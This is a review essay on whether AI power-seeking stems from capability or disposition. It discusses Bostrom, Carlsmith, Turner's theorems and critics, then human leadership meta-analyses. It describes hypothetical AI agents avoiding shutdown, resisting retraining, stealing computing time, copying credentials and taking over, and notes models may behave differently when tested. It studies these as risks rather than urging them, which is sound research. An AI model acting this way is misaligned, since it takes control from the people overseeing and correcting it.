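# Does AI power-seeking follow from capability or from disposition? The evidence from how humans gain power

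## Having power, seeking power and the traits that might explain them

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether AI systems will seek power simply because they become much more capable. Power-seeking may instead depend on a separate disposition, which a very capable system could have or lack.

The answer matters because many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that takes control away from people. If capability brings power-seeking with it, every advance in capability makes that outcome more likely, whatever the developers intend. If power-seeking depends mostly on disposition, a developer who trained the right dispositions could in principle build a very capable system that leaves people in control. Those who emphasize capability point out that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and those who emphasize disposition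 reply that the cleverest people seldom rule other people. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have spent decades measuring who gains power and who keeps it, so arguments from the human case can rest on data rather than anecdotes.

Power here means the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, through resources, authority or other people's cooperation. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep more power than the assigned task or role requires. A software agent that asks for access to a database it has been assigned to repair gains some power, but it is not seeking power in this sense. It would be seeking power if it also copied the administrator's password for later use.

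### Wanting, gaining and keeping

Wanting power, gaining it and keeping it are different things, though debates about AI often merge them. Gerald Ford, for example, became president of the United States without campaigning for the office. He was appointed vice-president in 1973 and became president in 1974, when Richard Nixon resigned, so no national electorate had voted for him in either role. In *Remarks by Gerald R. Ford Upon Being Sworn In as 38th President*, Ford (1974) told the country, "I have not sought this enormous responsibility, but I will not shirk it." Two years later he did seek it, running for a full term, but he lost to Jimmy Carter. He left after 895 days in office, by the count in the Gerald R. Ford Foundation's *40 Points*.

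Ford's swearing-in speech is hardly neutral evidence about his ambition, and he had led his party in the House of Representatives for years, which takes some desire for power. People can want power to different degrees, and a person can want one office and not another.

A prediction that capable AI systems will seek power is about whether they will want it, or at least whether they will choose options that bring it. A stable tendency to choose such options is enough, whether or not an AI model feels desire. A study of which employees become managers examines who gains power, which depends on ability, luck and the judgement of whoever does the promoting as well as on motivation. A study of how long rulers last examines who keeps power. A trait could contribute to wanting, gaining or keeping power without contributing to the other two. In particular, capability could make an attempt to gain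 power more likely to succeed without making an attempt more likely. Writers who expect capability to do both usually rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including power.

### Capability and disposition

Capability is how well an agent performs across tasks. A disposition is a stable tendency to choose some kinds of action over others, such as dominance, persistence or deference. Researchers measure an AI model's dispositions as propensities, which are the rates at which it behaves in given ways under stated conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

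In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) expressed the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. They started from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity θ, they gave each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and made the chance of success proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)). This product is high between the limits and falls on either side. If u goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1, which leaves the formula for ability.

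Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even though both may be able to calculate these averages.

Power-seeking partly fits this shape. An agent that never requests a permission will stall, and one that collects permissions it has no use for has exceeded the upper limit. But under the formula, power-seeking is excessive only when the agent fails at the task, whereas the worry about power is that extra power would often help an agent succeed. The upper limit therefore has to come from what the role allows rather than from a task score.

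Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also warn that many existing tests confuse propensity with capability, because the situations in them vary in difficulty. They wrote easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill. Tests for power-seeking face the same problem. A weak model that leaves the administrator's password alone may have failed to find it, and if the next generation of models takes the password more often, it may be because those models are more competent.

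Regulators have adopted the same vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page carries part of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. The code lists "power-seeking" as a model propensity, and long-horizon planning, manipulation and the evasion of human oversight as capabilities. It separately lists what it calls affordances, such as a model's access to tools and computing power and the amount of human supervision. This classification is a drafting decision and isn't evidence of where power-seeking comes from, but it allows for a model that has these capabilities without a propensity to seek power.

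Psychologists measure human dispositions with questionnaires or ratings from people who know the person, and they expect a trait to stay fairly stable over time and across situations. An AI model's dispositions are easier to change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* shifts a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Written instructions don't move a person's dominance score from one end of the scale to the other. A model's propensity score therefore means little without the system prompt used to measure it.

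### Why intelligence is only a rough counterpart of AI capability

The nearest human measure of capability is an intelligence test. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed a single factor, g, to explain this. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one such factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores on human test batteries. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and found that models good at one tended to be good at the rest.

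The resemblance between people and AI models may be superficial. As Krakauer points out, people in a study are a sample from a natural population, while AI models form an engineered sequence in which each is meant to improve on the last. The models learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers optimise them for benchmarks they already know. If a study includes both weak old models and strong new ones, scores on all the benchmarks will rise together, whether or not a common ability explains them.

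Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce such a table. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work to improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent reading because Anthropic's Claude models did well on tasks that involve acting on a computer and less well on vision and advanced mathematics. This is a second, smaller pattern in the data, and admittedly thin evidence. In a contingent world, a model that became skilled at mathematics would not also become skilled at gaining influence unless somebody trained that skill too, on purpose or by accident.

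Human and AI intelligence are also not measured on a common scale. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with the average set at 100. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the step from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100, and that indices of AI capability have the same problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to place people and models on one scale, but had difficulty with tests that are trivial for humans and hard for models. "This system is five times as intelligent as a person" therefore has no settled meaning, and nobody can use it to extrapolate from results about human intelligence.

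The most important mismatch is that performance "across tasks" is broader than what an intelligence test measures. It includes persuasion, bargaining and long-range planning, most of which the test leaves out. If a study found that people gained power through social skill and that IQ hardly mattered, that would be evidence against intelligence as the explanation. Capability in the broad sense could still explain their success, because it includes social skill.

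### How to read the studies

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two measurements follow a straight-line relation. It is 0 when there is no such relation and 1 when the measurements fall exactly on a rising line. Researchers usually describe how far a person is from the average on a trait in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people spread around that average. On an IQ test one standard deviation is 15 points, so a person two standard deviations above the average of 100 scores 130, higher than about 98% of people.

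A trait that correlates at .27 with leadership is associated with about 7% of the variance, or spread, in leadership scores (.27² = .073). The other 93% is associated with other things. With the same correlation, a person two standard deviations above the mean on the trait would be expected to score about half a standard deviation above the mean on leadership (2 × .27 = .54), which is higher than roughly 70% of people.

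Someone who thinks the trait matters and someone who doubts it could both cite the correlation of .27 accurately. If both measurements follow a normal distribution, a person two standard deviations above average on the trait has about a 1 in 15 chance of being at least that far above average on leadership, compared with about 1 in 44 for a person picked at random. The chance is nearly three times as high, but the great majority of people with that much of the trait still don't reach the same level on leadership.

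We also can't tell from the 7% what causes what. A trait may help people rise, a high position may strengthen the trait, or wealthy parents may help their children get both higher test scores and useful contacts.

A small study can be far off by chance, so researchers combine many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and usually gives larger studies more weight. In the kind that DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe, the analyst also estimates how much of the disagreement among studies comes from chance and how much from flaws that differ between them, such as unreliable measures. The remaining disagreement deserves as much attention as the average, because a mean of .27 could come from studies that all found something close to .27, or from a mix of settings where the trait matters a lot and settings where it is useless.

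Many meta-analyses report a corrected correlation, adjusted upward for measurement error and sometimes for range restriction. Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. If colleagues' ratings of a leader have a reliability of .64, where 1 means no error, the standard correction divides the observed correlation by .8, the square root of .64, so .20 becomes .25.

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers only part of a trait's full spread. In a study of army officers who all had to pass the same entrance exam, low scorers are missing and the exam will seem to predict less than it would among the public. If scores in the whole population spread one and a half times as widely as among the officers, the usual formula lifts .20 to about .29. That figure describes a population that nobody in the study tested. (AI systems may fall outside the human range altogether,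 which becomes an objection to the whole human analogy.)

Researchers disagree about how often to apply this correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argued that research on hiring had overcorrected for decades. Analysts took their correction factors from studies that tested job applicants, where restriction can be severe, and applied them to studies of current employees, where it is usually slight and which made up about 80% of the total. Sackett and colleagues prefer no correction to one without a sound basis. A reply, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, called the advice on studies of current employees "sensational" and objected that most of the new estimates were the uncorrected ones. Until the dispute is settled, a corrected figure is best read beside the uncorrected one.

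Researchers also distinguish leadership emergence from leadership effectiveness. Emergence is being seen or chosen as a leader by others. Researchers measure it by asking a group's members whom they regard as the leader, or by recording who wins the position. Effectiveness is how well a leader or the leader's group performs once the leader is in place, and researchers measure it using superiors' ratings or the group's results. A confident talker can emerge as leader and then lead badly. Emergence is closer to gaining power, though a person can emerge as leader without having wanted to, as Ford did.

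### What each kind of evidence can show

Threat models are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system might come to do great harm. They can show that power-seeking follows from certain assumptions about an agent and its goals, but we need empirical evidence to tell whether real systems meet those assumptions.

Leadership meta-analyses estimate how strongly a trait is linked to leadership, on average, across many settings. They are less able to show which came first, because many of the underlying studies measure the trait and the position at the same time. Long-term and population studies are better at showing the order. If the state tests young men at conscription and later records show who entered parliament, the office cannot have produced the test score, though family background could have influenced both.

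Researchers studying psychopathy and narcissism in organisations test the role of disposition directly, by examining whether people who care little for others, or who crave admiration, rise further. Their results depend heavily on how they measured those traits and whom they could recruit. Selectorate theory, a formal model of whose support a ruler needs to keep power, leaves out personality. If the model fits history well, that would suggest that the rules by which people compete for power can matter more than their traits.

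Researchers can put an AI model through the same situation hundreds of times and change one feature of it, which no one can do with presidents. *Propensity Inference* (2026) estimates how much different features of a test environment contribute to unsanctioned behaviour, and compares models grouped by capability. This is close to a direct test of whether capability or something else drives the behaviour, at least in the test environment. The result is harder to apply to ordinary use, because a model may recognise an evaluation and act differently in it. Observations of AI agents working in groups are closer to ordinary use but allow less control. When one agent ends up directing the others, its skill, its tendencies and the way somebody set up the group could each explain why.

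## What AI threat models say about intelligence and power-seeking

The main arguments that capable AI systems would seek power start from an ordinary goal and work out what would help an agent achieve it, without assuming that the agent would enjoy having power. Omohundro (2007) made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

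Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition makes power-seeking a default that developers could in principle train away. Much of the later debate is about how strong the default is and how hard it would be to counteract.

### Goals and means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) split the argument into a thesis about goals and a thesis about means. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. According to the thesis about goals, called the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent system could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

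Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, and noted that his thesis is about what is possible, not what is easy to build. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, disputes the further assumption that a system could in practice become radically capable and still keep a pointless goal through open-ended reflection. If the post is right, we should expect fewer highly capable systems with pointless goals to exist, but that would not refute Bostrom's claim that such systems are possible.

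The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goals. People often use it to argue that a very intelligent system wouldn't necessarily be benevolent, but the same reasoning applies to valuing power for its own sake. If the thesis is right, any argument that intelligence leads to power-seeking has to rest on power being a means to other goals.

Instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with a wide range of final goals, supplies that step. Bostrom listed five such things: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how much of them an agent could use. A system that had to make 32 paperclips could make them and then spend extra resources on repeatedly checking the count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

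Capability matters to this argument in two ways. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that power would help. Mature technology also makes resources easier to acquire and useful for more purposes, so it makes sense to acquire more of them. Bostrom also described conditions in which acquisition isn't worthwhile, for instance when an agent lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or when rivals of similar ability have already taken them. Most people are in roughly that position. Bostrom's prediction of unlimited acquisition was about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, so the modest ambitions of ordinary people neither refute nor support it.

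### Carlsmith's premises

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned this reasoning into a chain of premises about systems that people might actually build. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them, and in slightly simpler words they are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
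3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind, with goals that people would endorse, than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Capability matters most in premises 1 and 5, which require systems that can plan and can win, while goals matter most in premises 3 and 4. The premises don't imply that a capable system with acceptable goals would seek power over people, so Carlsmith's argument depends on more than capability.

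Carlsmith later decided that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he set out the conditions an agent must meet to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways nobody intended. It must make plans, include rogue plans among those it considers, and carry out its plans coherently. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future to have time to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to break into another computer, however useful the extra processing power would be.

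Finally, the rogue plan has to look better overall than the best alternative. Carlsmith breaks this comparison into parts, which we can write as a rough inequality. Let p be the agent's estimate of its chance of success, A the value it places on the power it would gain, F the cost of failing, I its aversion to what it would have to do along the way, and S its satisfaction with the best plan that doesn't involve going rogue. The agent goes rogue if

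pA − (1 − p)F − I > S.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. Suppose that for her A = 100, F = 100, I = 10 and S = 20 (these numbers are only for illustration). With a 50% chance of success, the left side is −10, so she stays in her job. If she were a better hacker, with a 90% chance of success, the left side would be 70 and she would steal the money, even though her values and scruples would be the same.

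Capability can therefore make an attempt more likely without changing what the agent cares about, though not for every agent. If the employee prefers her present life to $10 million on the run, A is lower than S, and no value of p makes the attempt worthwhile. Strong scruples have the same effect, unless she is clever enough to find a route they don't rule out.

Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that plan coherently and care about outcomes, because customers want agents that can run a company or finish a week-long project. He is less sure that such agents, even superintelligent ones, would usually find going rogue worthwhile.

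### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which was presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2021, gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. It models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, each with a reward, and a set of actions that move the agent between them. The agent follows an optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

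A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and reach a junction where it chooses one of three permanent states, A, B or C. Suppose we draw a reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it heads for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is the best policy in three cases out of four. If staying on led to 99 end states, it would be the best policy in 99 cases out of 100.

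Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The full theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. An agent with a reward of 10 for being off and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C will shut down. But only 6 of the 24 ways to assign those four rewards to the four end states put the 10 on "off". In general, if the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions favour the first action as favour the second.

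The agent in this theorem is always optimal, which is how Turner and colleagues formalize "highly intelligent". Capability is therefore fixed at its maximum and only the goals vary, so the theorem can't show whether a model would seek more power if it became twice as capable. "Seeking power" also has a weaker meaning here than in Carlsmith's premises, because an agent that stays on when nobody has asked it to shut down counts as seeking power.

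An agent's patience strongly affects how often it avoids shutdown. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the reward for "off" with the reward for the junction and shuts down half the time. It maximises what it cares about just as well as the patient agent does. The patient agent's stronger tendency to stay on comes from its concern for later rewards, not from greater skill.

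*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two extensions of the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency holds for a broad class of decision-makers that aren't optimal, provided changing a parameter can redirect them from one goal to another. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar looked only at goals compatible with an agent's training, and argued that an agent that has learned one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both extensions still describe tendencies across many goals and don't establish what any particular agent would do. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward.

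### How an agent chooses among plans

An agent's surroundings can't produce convergence by themselves. They determine which plans are available and how likely each is to work, but the agent's behavior also depends on how it comes up with plans and chooses among them. Suppose the surest way to finish a research project involves stealing computing time and has a 95% chance of success, while the best honest plan has an 80% chance. An agent that selects only for success will steal, while one that rules out theft will accept the lower chance. Even if the two agents are equally good at finding plans and estimating the odds, their dispositions determine whether they will give up 15 percentage points to stay honest.

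The claim that most plans for achieving something very difficult are dangerous also can't predict what an agent will do unless we assume something about how it picks among the successful plans. If it picked at random, its chance of picking a dangerous plan would equal the proportion of those plans that are dangerous, but no developer is trying to build an agent that picks at random.

I think somebody has to show that training reliably picks out safe plans, because a count of plans could still be a good first guess. A shuffled pack of cards almost never comes out in order because there are so many possible orders, even though someone could arrange it deliberately. If nearly all the plans that achieved some great scientific advance were dangerous, it would be little comfort that a safe agent was possible in principle. But the count doesn't show that training resembles shuffling, and developers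 put a lot of effort into steering training toward safe plans.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows from this. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. Goal realization is the claim that certain things, such as money, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

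Each claim is stronger than the one before, and Carlsmith's last two premises depend on the strongest. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for a large gain in one.

Thorstad also objects to the theorem with a thought experiment. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. In the small example above, replacing "off" with five separate permanent dream states would make going to sleep optimal in five cases out of eight. If that prediction is sound, developers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much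 the same, then counting states was already a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

He also objects that the reshuffled reward functions may not be equally likely. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could in principle have had values that favoured robbing her. We don't usually think it was luck that they didn't, and listing many other crimes they could have committed wouldn't change our minds. Their upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training may do the same for an AI system.

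Krakovna and Kramar give the best reply to this complaint because they count only goals that fit the agent's training, which excludes most of the absurd cases. The remaining danger depends on how many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in training, which is hard to know.

Carlsmith's essay contains a reply to the bank-robbery example. If a system could take over very easily and by many routes, it wouldn't have to worry about failure and could probably find a route that its scruples allowed. Even a slight preference for being in control might then be enough to make it take over. This seems right for an agent whose scruples cover only particular methods, but it doesn't work against an agent that objects to the outcome itself. Thorstad is presumably such an agent, since he wouldn't rob the bank even if he could get away with it.

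Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it could recognise the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do if it really had the option, because on the orthogonality thesis a system can understand morality perfectly well without caring about it.

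The philosopher Dmitri Gallow challenges the same argument in "Instrumental Divergence" by assuming very little about what an agent wants and working out how much follows. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) summarises the result: convergence holds only for preserving one's options, preserving one's current aims and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

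Defenders of the threat models can answer that these tendencies are worrying enough. An agent that protects its aims and keeps its options open has some reason to resist retraining and shutdown, two of the main ways people could correct it. Defenders can also point out that many of the agents companies want to build will have to work towards goals over months or years. Adding that assumption makes the case for power-seeking stronger than it is on Gallow's minimal premises, but the case then rests on what the agents are trying to do and how far ahead they look, as well as on their intelligence.

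*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) reaches a similar position by distinguishing between kinds of power. Any agent that plans for a distant goal will want its plan to survive surprises. A traveller with money for a taxi can still reach the airport when the bus breaks down, and in that sense has more power than a traveller without it. Seeking this kind of power takes planning ability, so it depends on capability. Whether an agent would also seek control over the resources that people need depends on its goal and its other abilities. A system that calculates the digits of pi might seize the chip factories, or it might do better to support a healthy economy that keeps inventing better chips. Levinstein and Rushing observe that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI system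 would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity.

### The appeal to human cases

In 2019, two other critics, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. According to Turing Post's *AI taking over the world*, they held that intelligence provides the means to a goal and never the goal itself, that AI systems did not go through the evolution that shaped human motives, and that dominance-seeking is tied more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. Turner and colleagues cite Zador and LeCun's article and a 2020 exchange between Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the possibility that the worry comes from projecting human traits onto machines.

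Zador and LeCun agree almost completely with Bostrom about goals, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. They disagree with him about whether an agent with no drive to dominate would still seek power as a means to something else. Testosterone is relevant to that drive but has little bearing on the reasoning that power would help achieve other goals. Testing the role of this reasoning in people would require comparing more and less intelligent people who have the same long-range goals to see which of them pursue more power.

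The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel makes a different argument from human cases in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. On his account, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Training a model to be very good at coding therefore needn't bring it much power.

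Patel's claim is mostly about having power, while the threat models are about seeking it. He grants that an AI system could be power-seeking, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. His argument bears on seeking only indirectly, through p in the inequality above. If power depends on other people's trust, a brilliant agent that nobody trusts may judge its chances poor and not try.

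The absence of physicists at the top is also compatible with intelligence mattering a good deal. One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If a job requires several traits at once, the people who get it won't usually have the most of any single trait, even when each trait helps. Another reader replied that one AI system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people and run as thousands of cooperating copies, a possibility about which human careers provide little evidence.

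The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which regards AI takeover as one of the world's most pressing problems, concedes much of what these critics say. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* agrees that greater intelligence doesn't always lead to power-seeking, and that many of the smartest people end up studying obscure topics in academia. It attributes people's restraint to their circumstances. Humans are roughly evenly matched and gain a lot from cooperation, whereas future AI systems might greatly outmatch people, not need them, and lack the evolved instincts that make people cooperate.

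I find this explanation plausible, but if human restraint reflects human circumstances, human conquest may too. Our dominance over other species would then be weaker support for the threat models. 80,000 Hours also cites the researcher Richard Ngo's view that an AI system would benefit from seeking power only if its goals were large-scale or long-term. 80,000 Hours doubts that this is very reassuring, because companies would like AI systems that can replace chief executives.

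### Three hypotheses and their predictions

I'll use "the capability hypothesis" to mean that capability alone leads to power-seeking. On this view, any agent that plans well enough will notice that power is useful and seek it, whatever its goals. If the hypothesis is true, intelligence should predict which people try to gain power, even among people with the same personality. Each more capable generation of AI models should also seek power more often, including on short tasks and after training that rewards deference. None of the writers above defends a version quite this simple, but it is the one that the human evidence could most easily refute.

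The disposition hypothesis is that disposition determines whether an agent seeks power, and capability determines only whether the attempt succeeds. If so, dominant people should seek power at every level of intelligence, and among those who try, the more intelligent should tend to succeed more often. Two equally capable AI models with different training could differ greatly in their tendency to seek power. A more capable model with the same disposition as a weaker one would make no more attempts, but more of its attempts would succeed.

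Under the long-range-goals hypothesis, capability raises power-seeking only in agents that already pursue long-range goals. Intelligence should correlate with power-seeking among people committed to a large, distant aim, but only weakly among everyone else. In tests of AI models, a long-range goal should increase power-seeking more in a strong model than in a weak one, and the two should behave similarly on a ten-minute errand. This hypothesis is the closest to Carlsmith's later essay and to the contrast between patient and short-sighted agents in Turner and colleagues' model.

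Data on who holds power can't easily separate these hypotheses, because all of them are compatible with rulers being somewhat more intelligent than average. Intelligent people might try to gain power more often, or they might succeed more often when they try. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to count attempts, including failed ones, and study people who never tried.

Even a count of attempts can be misleading. Stronger AI models, like the better hacker in Carlsmith's example, may try more often simply because they are more likely to succeed. A fairer test would make seizing power equally easy for weak and strong models, then vary how far into the future their goals extend.

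## Meta-analyses of intelligence, personality and leadership

In several hundred studies, psychologists have compared people's scores on intelligence tests and personality questionnaires with whether they end up leading a group or how well they lead it. Psychologists have seldom counted failed attempts to gain power, so most of this work is about gaining power rather than seeking it. The power is often slight, as when a student steers an hour's discussion among a few classmates. In a smaller body of work, researchers have asked people whether they want to lead, which is closer to the question on which the capability and disposition hypotheses differ.

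### Tested and perceived intelligence

For decades many psychologists believed that traits hardly mattered for leadership. Reviews by Ralph Stogdill in 1948 and Richard Mann in 1959 found no trait that separated leaders from other people in every situation. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) describe how such critiques led scholars to look beyond traits. According to Zaccaro (2007), research in the 1980s challenged the evidence behind this view. This research included a 1986 meta-analysis by Robert Lord, Christy De Vader and George Alliger, which Hoffman, Woehr and colleagues call "seminal" in *Great man or great myth?* (2011).

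Lord and his co-authors argued that readers had misunderstood the old reviews, which were about whom people see as a leader and contained little about how well leaders perform. They averaged the results statistically and found that intelligence and dominance were both reliably linked to being seen as a leader, with a corrected correlation of about .50 for intelligence. They also concluded that most of the disagreement among the studies came from differences in method, which left less reason to think that a trait helps only in certain situations.

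Eighteen years later, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 independent samples and found a corrected correlation of .21, or .27 with a further correction for range restriction, which is about half the earlier estimate of .50. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also have the higher leadership score 50% of the time with no correlation, about 57% with a correlation of .21, 59% with .27 and 67% with .50.

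A likely reason for the drop is that the 1986 analysis by Lord and his co-authors drew on far fewer studies. It looked only at perceptions of leadership, but that can't explain the drop, because Judge and colleagues found that intelligence correlated equally well with perceptual and objective measures of leadership. Some studies test people's intelligence, and others ask teammates or observers how intelligent a person seems. Perceived intelligence correlated more strongly with leadership, so an average also depends heavily on the mix of studies.

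One explanation for the gap between perceived and tested intelligence is implicit leadership theory, which holds that people have a rough idea of what a leader is like and that this idea includes intelligence. If Maria has been running the discussion, her teammates may conclude that she is bright. A researcher who asks them about her leadership and her intelligence will then find a strong correlation that is weak evidence of her reasoning ability. A defender of the capability hypothesis could answer that teammates notice real abilities that the test leaves out, such as good judgement about people. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and we can't determine how much each contributes from a correlation between two sets of ratings.

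Judge and colleagues also found support for cognitive resource theory, which holds that a leader's intelligence helps mainly when the leader is under little stress and tells the group what to do. Giving directions would matter because a group can't benefit from a good plan that its leader keeps to herself. If the theory is right, the effect of a capability on leadership depends partly on a disposition to use it to direct other people.

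### Personality traits

The most widely used description of personality has five broad traits: extraversion (being sociable and assertive), conscientiousness (being organised and persistent), openness to experience (curiosity and imagination), neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and agreeableness (kindness and cooperation). *Personality and leadership* (2002), by Timothy Judge, Joyce Bono, Remus Ilies and Megan Gerhardt, combined 222 correlations from 73 samples and reported results separately for leadership emergence and effectiveness.

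| Trait | Leadership overall | Emergence | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .31 | .33 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 | .33 | .16 |
| Openness | .24 | .24 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | −.24 | −.24 | −.22 |
| Agreeableness | .08 | .05 | .21 |

The fairest comparison is with the figure of .21 for intelligence, because the personality figures don't include a correction for range restriction. Extraversion and conscientiousness come out ahead, though not by much. Of two people picked at random, the more extraverted would have the higher leadership score about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the more intelligent. The gap is wider if we use all five traits to predict leadership together. Their combined correlation with it was .48, which corresponds to about 23% of the variance, while intelligence alone corresponds to about 4%. (That comparison flatters personality a little,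 since it sets five scores against one.)

Agreeableness had almost no correlation with emerging as a leader, yet agreeable leaders were more effective than disagreeable ones. Conscientiousness correlated twice as strongly with emergence as with effectiveness. So the traits that help a person become a leader aren't quite the same as those that help them lead effectively.

Part of extraversion's advantage may come from the questionnaires, which commonly include questions about assertiveness. If someone reports that she often takes charge, and her teammates then report that she took charge, the researcher has collected much the same information twice. Intelligence tests don't have this problem, because solving number puzzles isn't a form of leading.

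Hoffman and colleagues went beyond the five broad traits, gathering 187 studies of 25 traits and skills with a total sample of 146,851. They looked only at leaders' effectiveness. Its corrected correlation was .35 with dominance, .29 with both energy and honesty, and .28 with achievement motivation. The estimates varied a lot between studies, even after statistical corrections, so a trait that helps a great deal in one workplace may do little in another. Dominance, for instance, mattered more in businesses than in government organisations.

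They also found correlations of .52 for decision making, .40 for management skills, .39 for problem solving and .30 for interpersonal skills. These skills are capabilities in the broad sense, so comparing only IQ with dominance overstates the case for disposition. The skill figures need some caution, because a superior who thinks highly of a manager may well rate both her decisions and her leadership generously.

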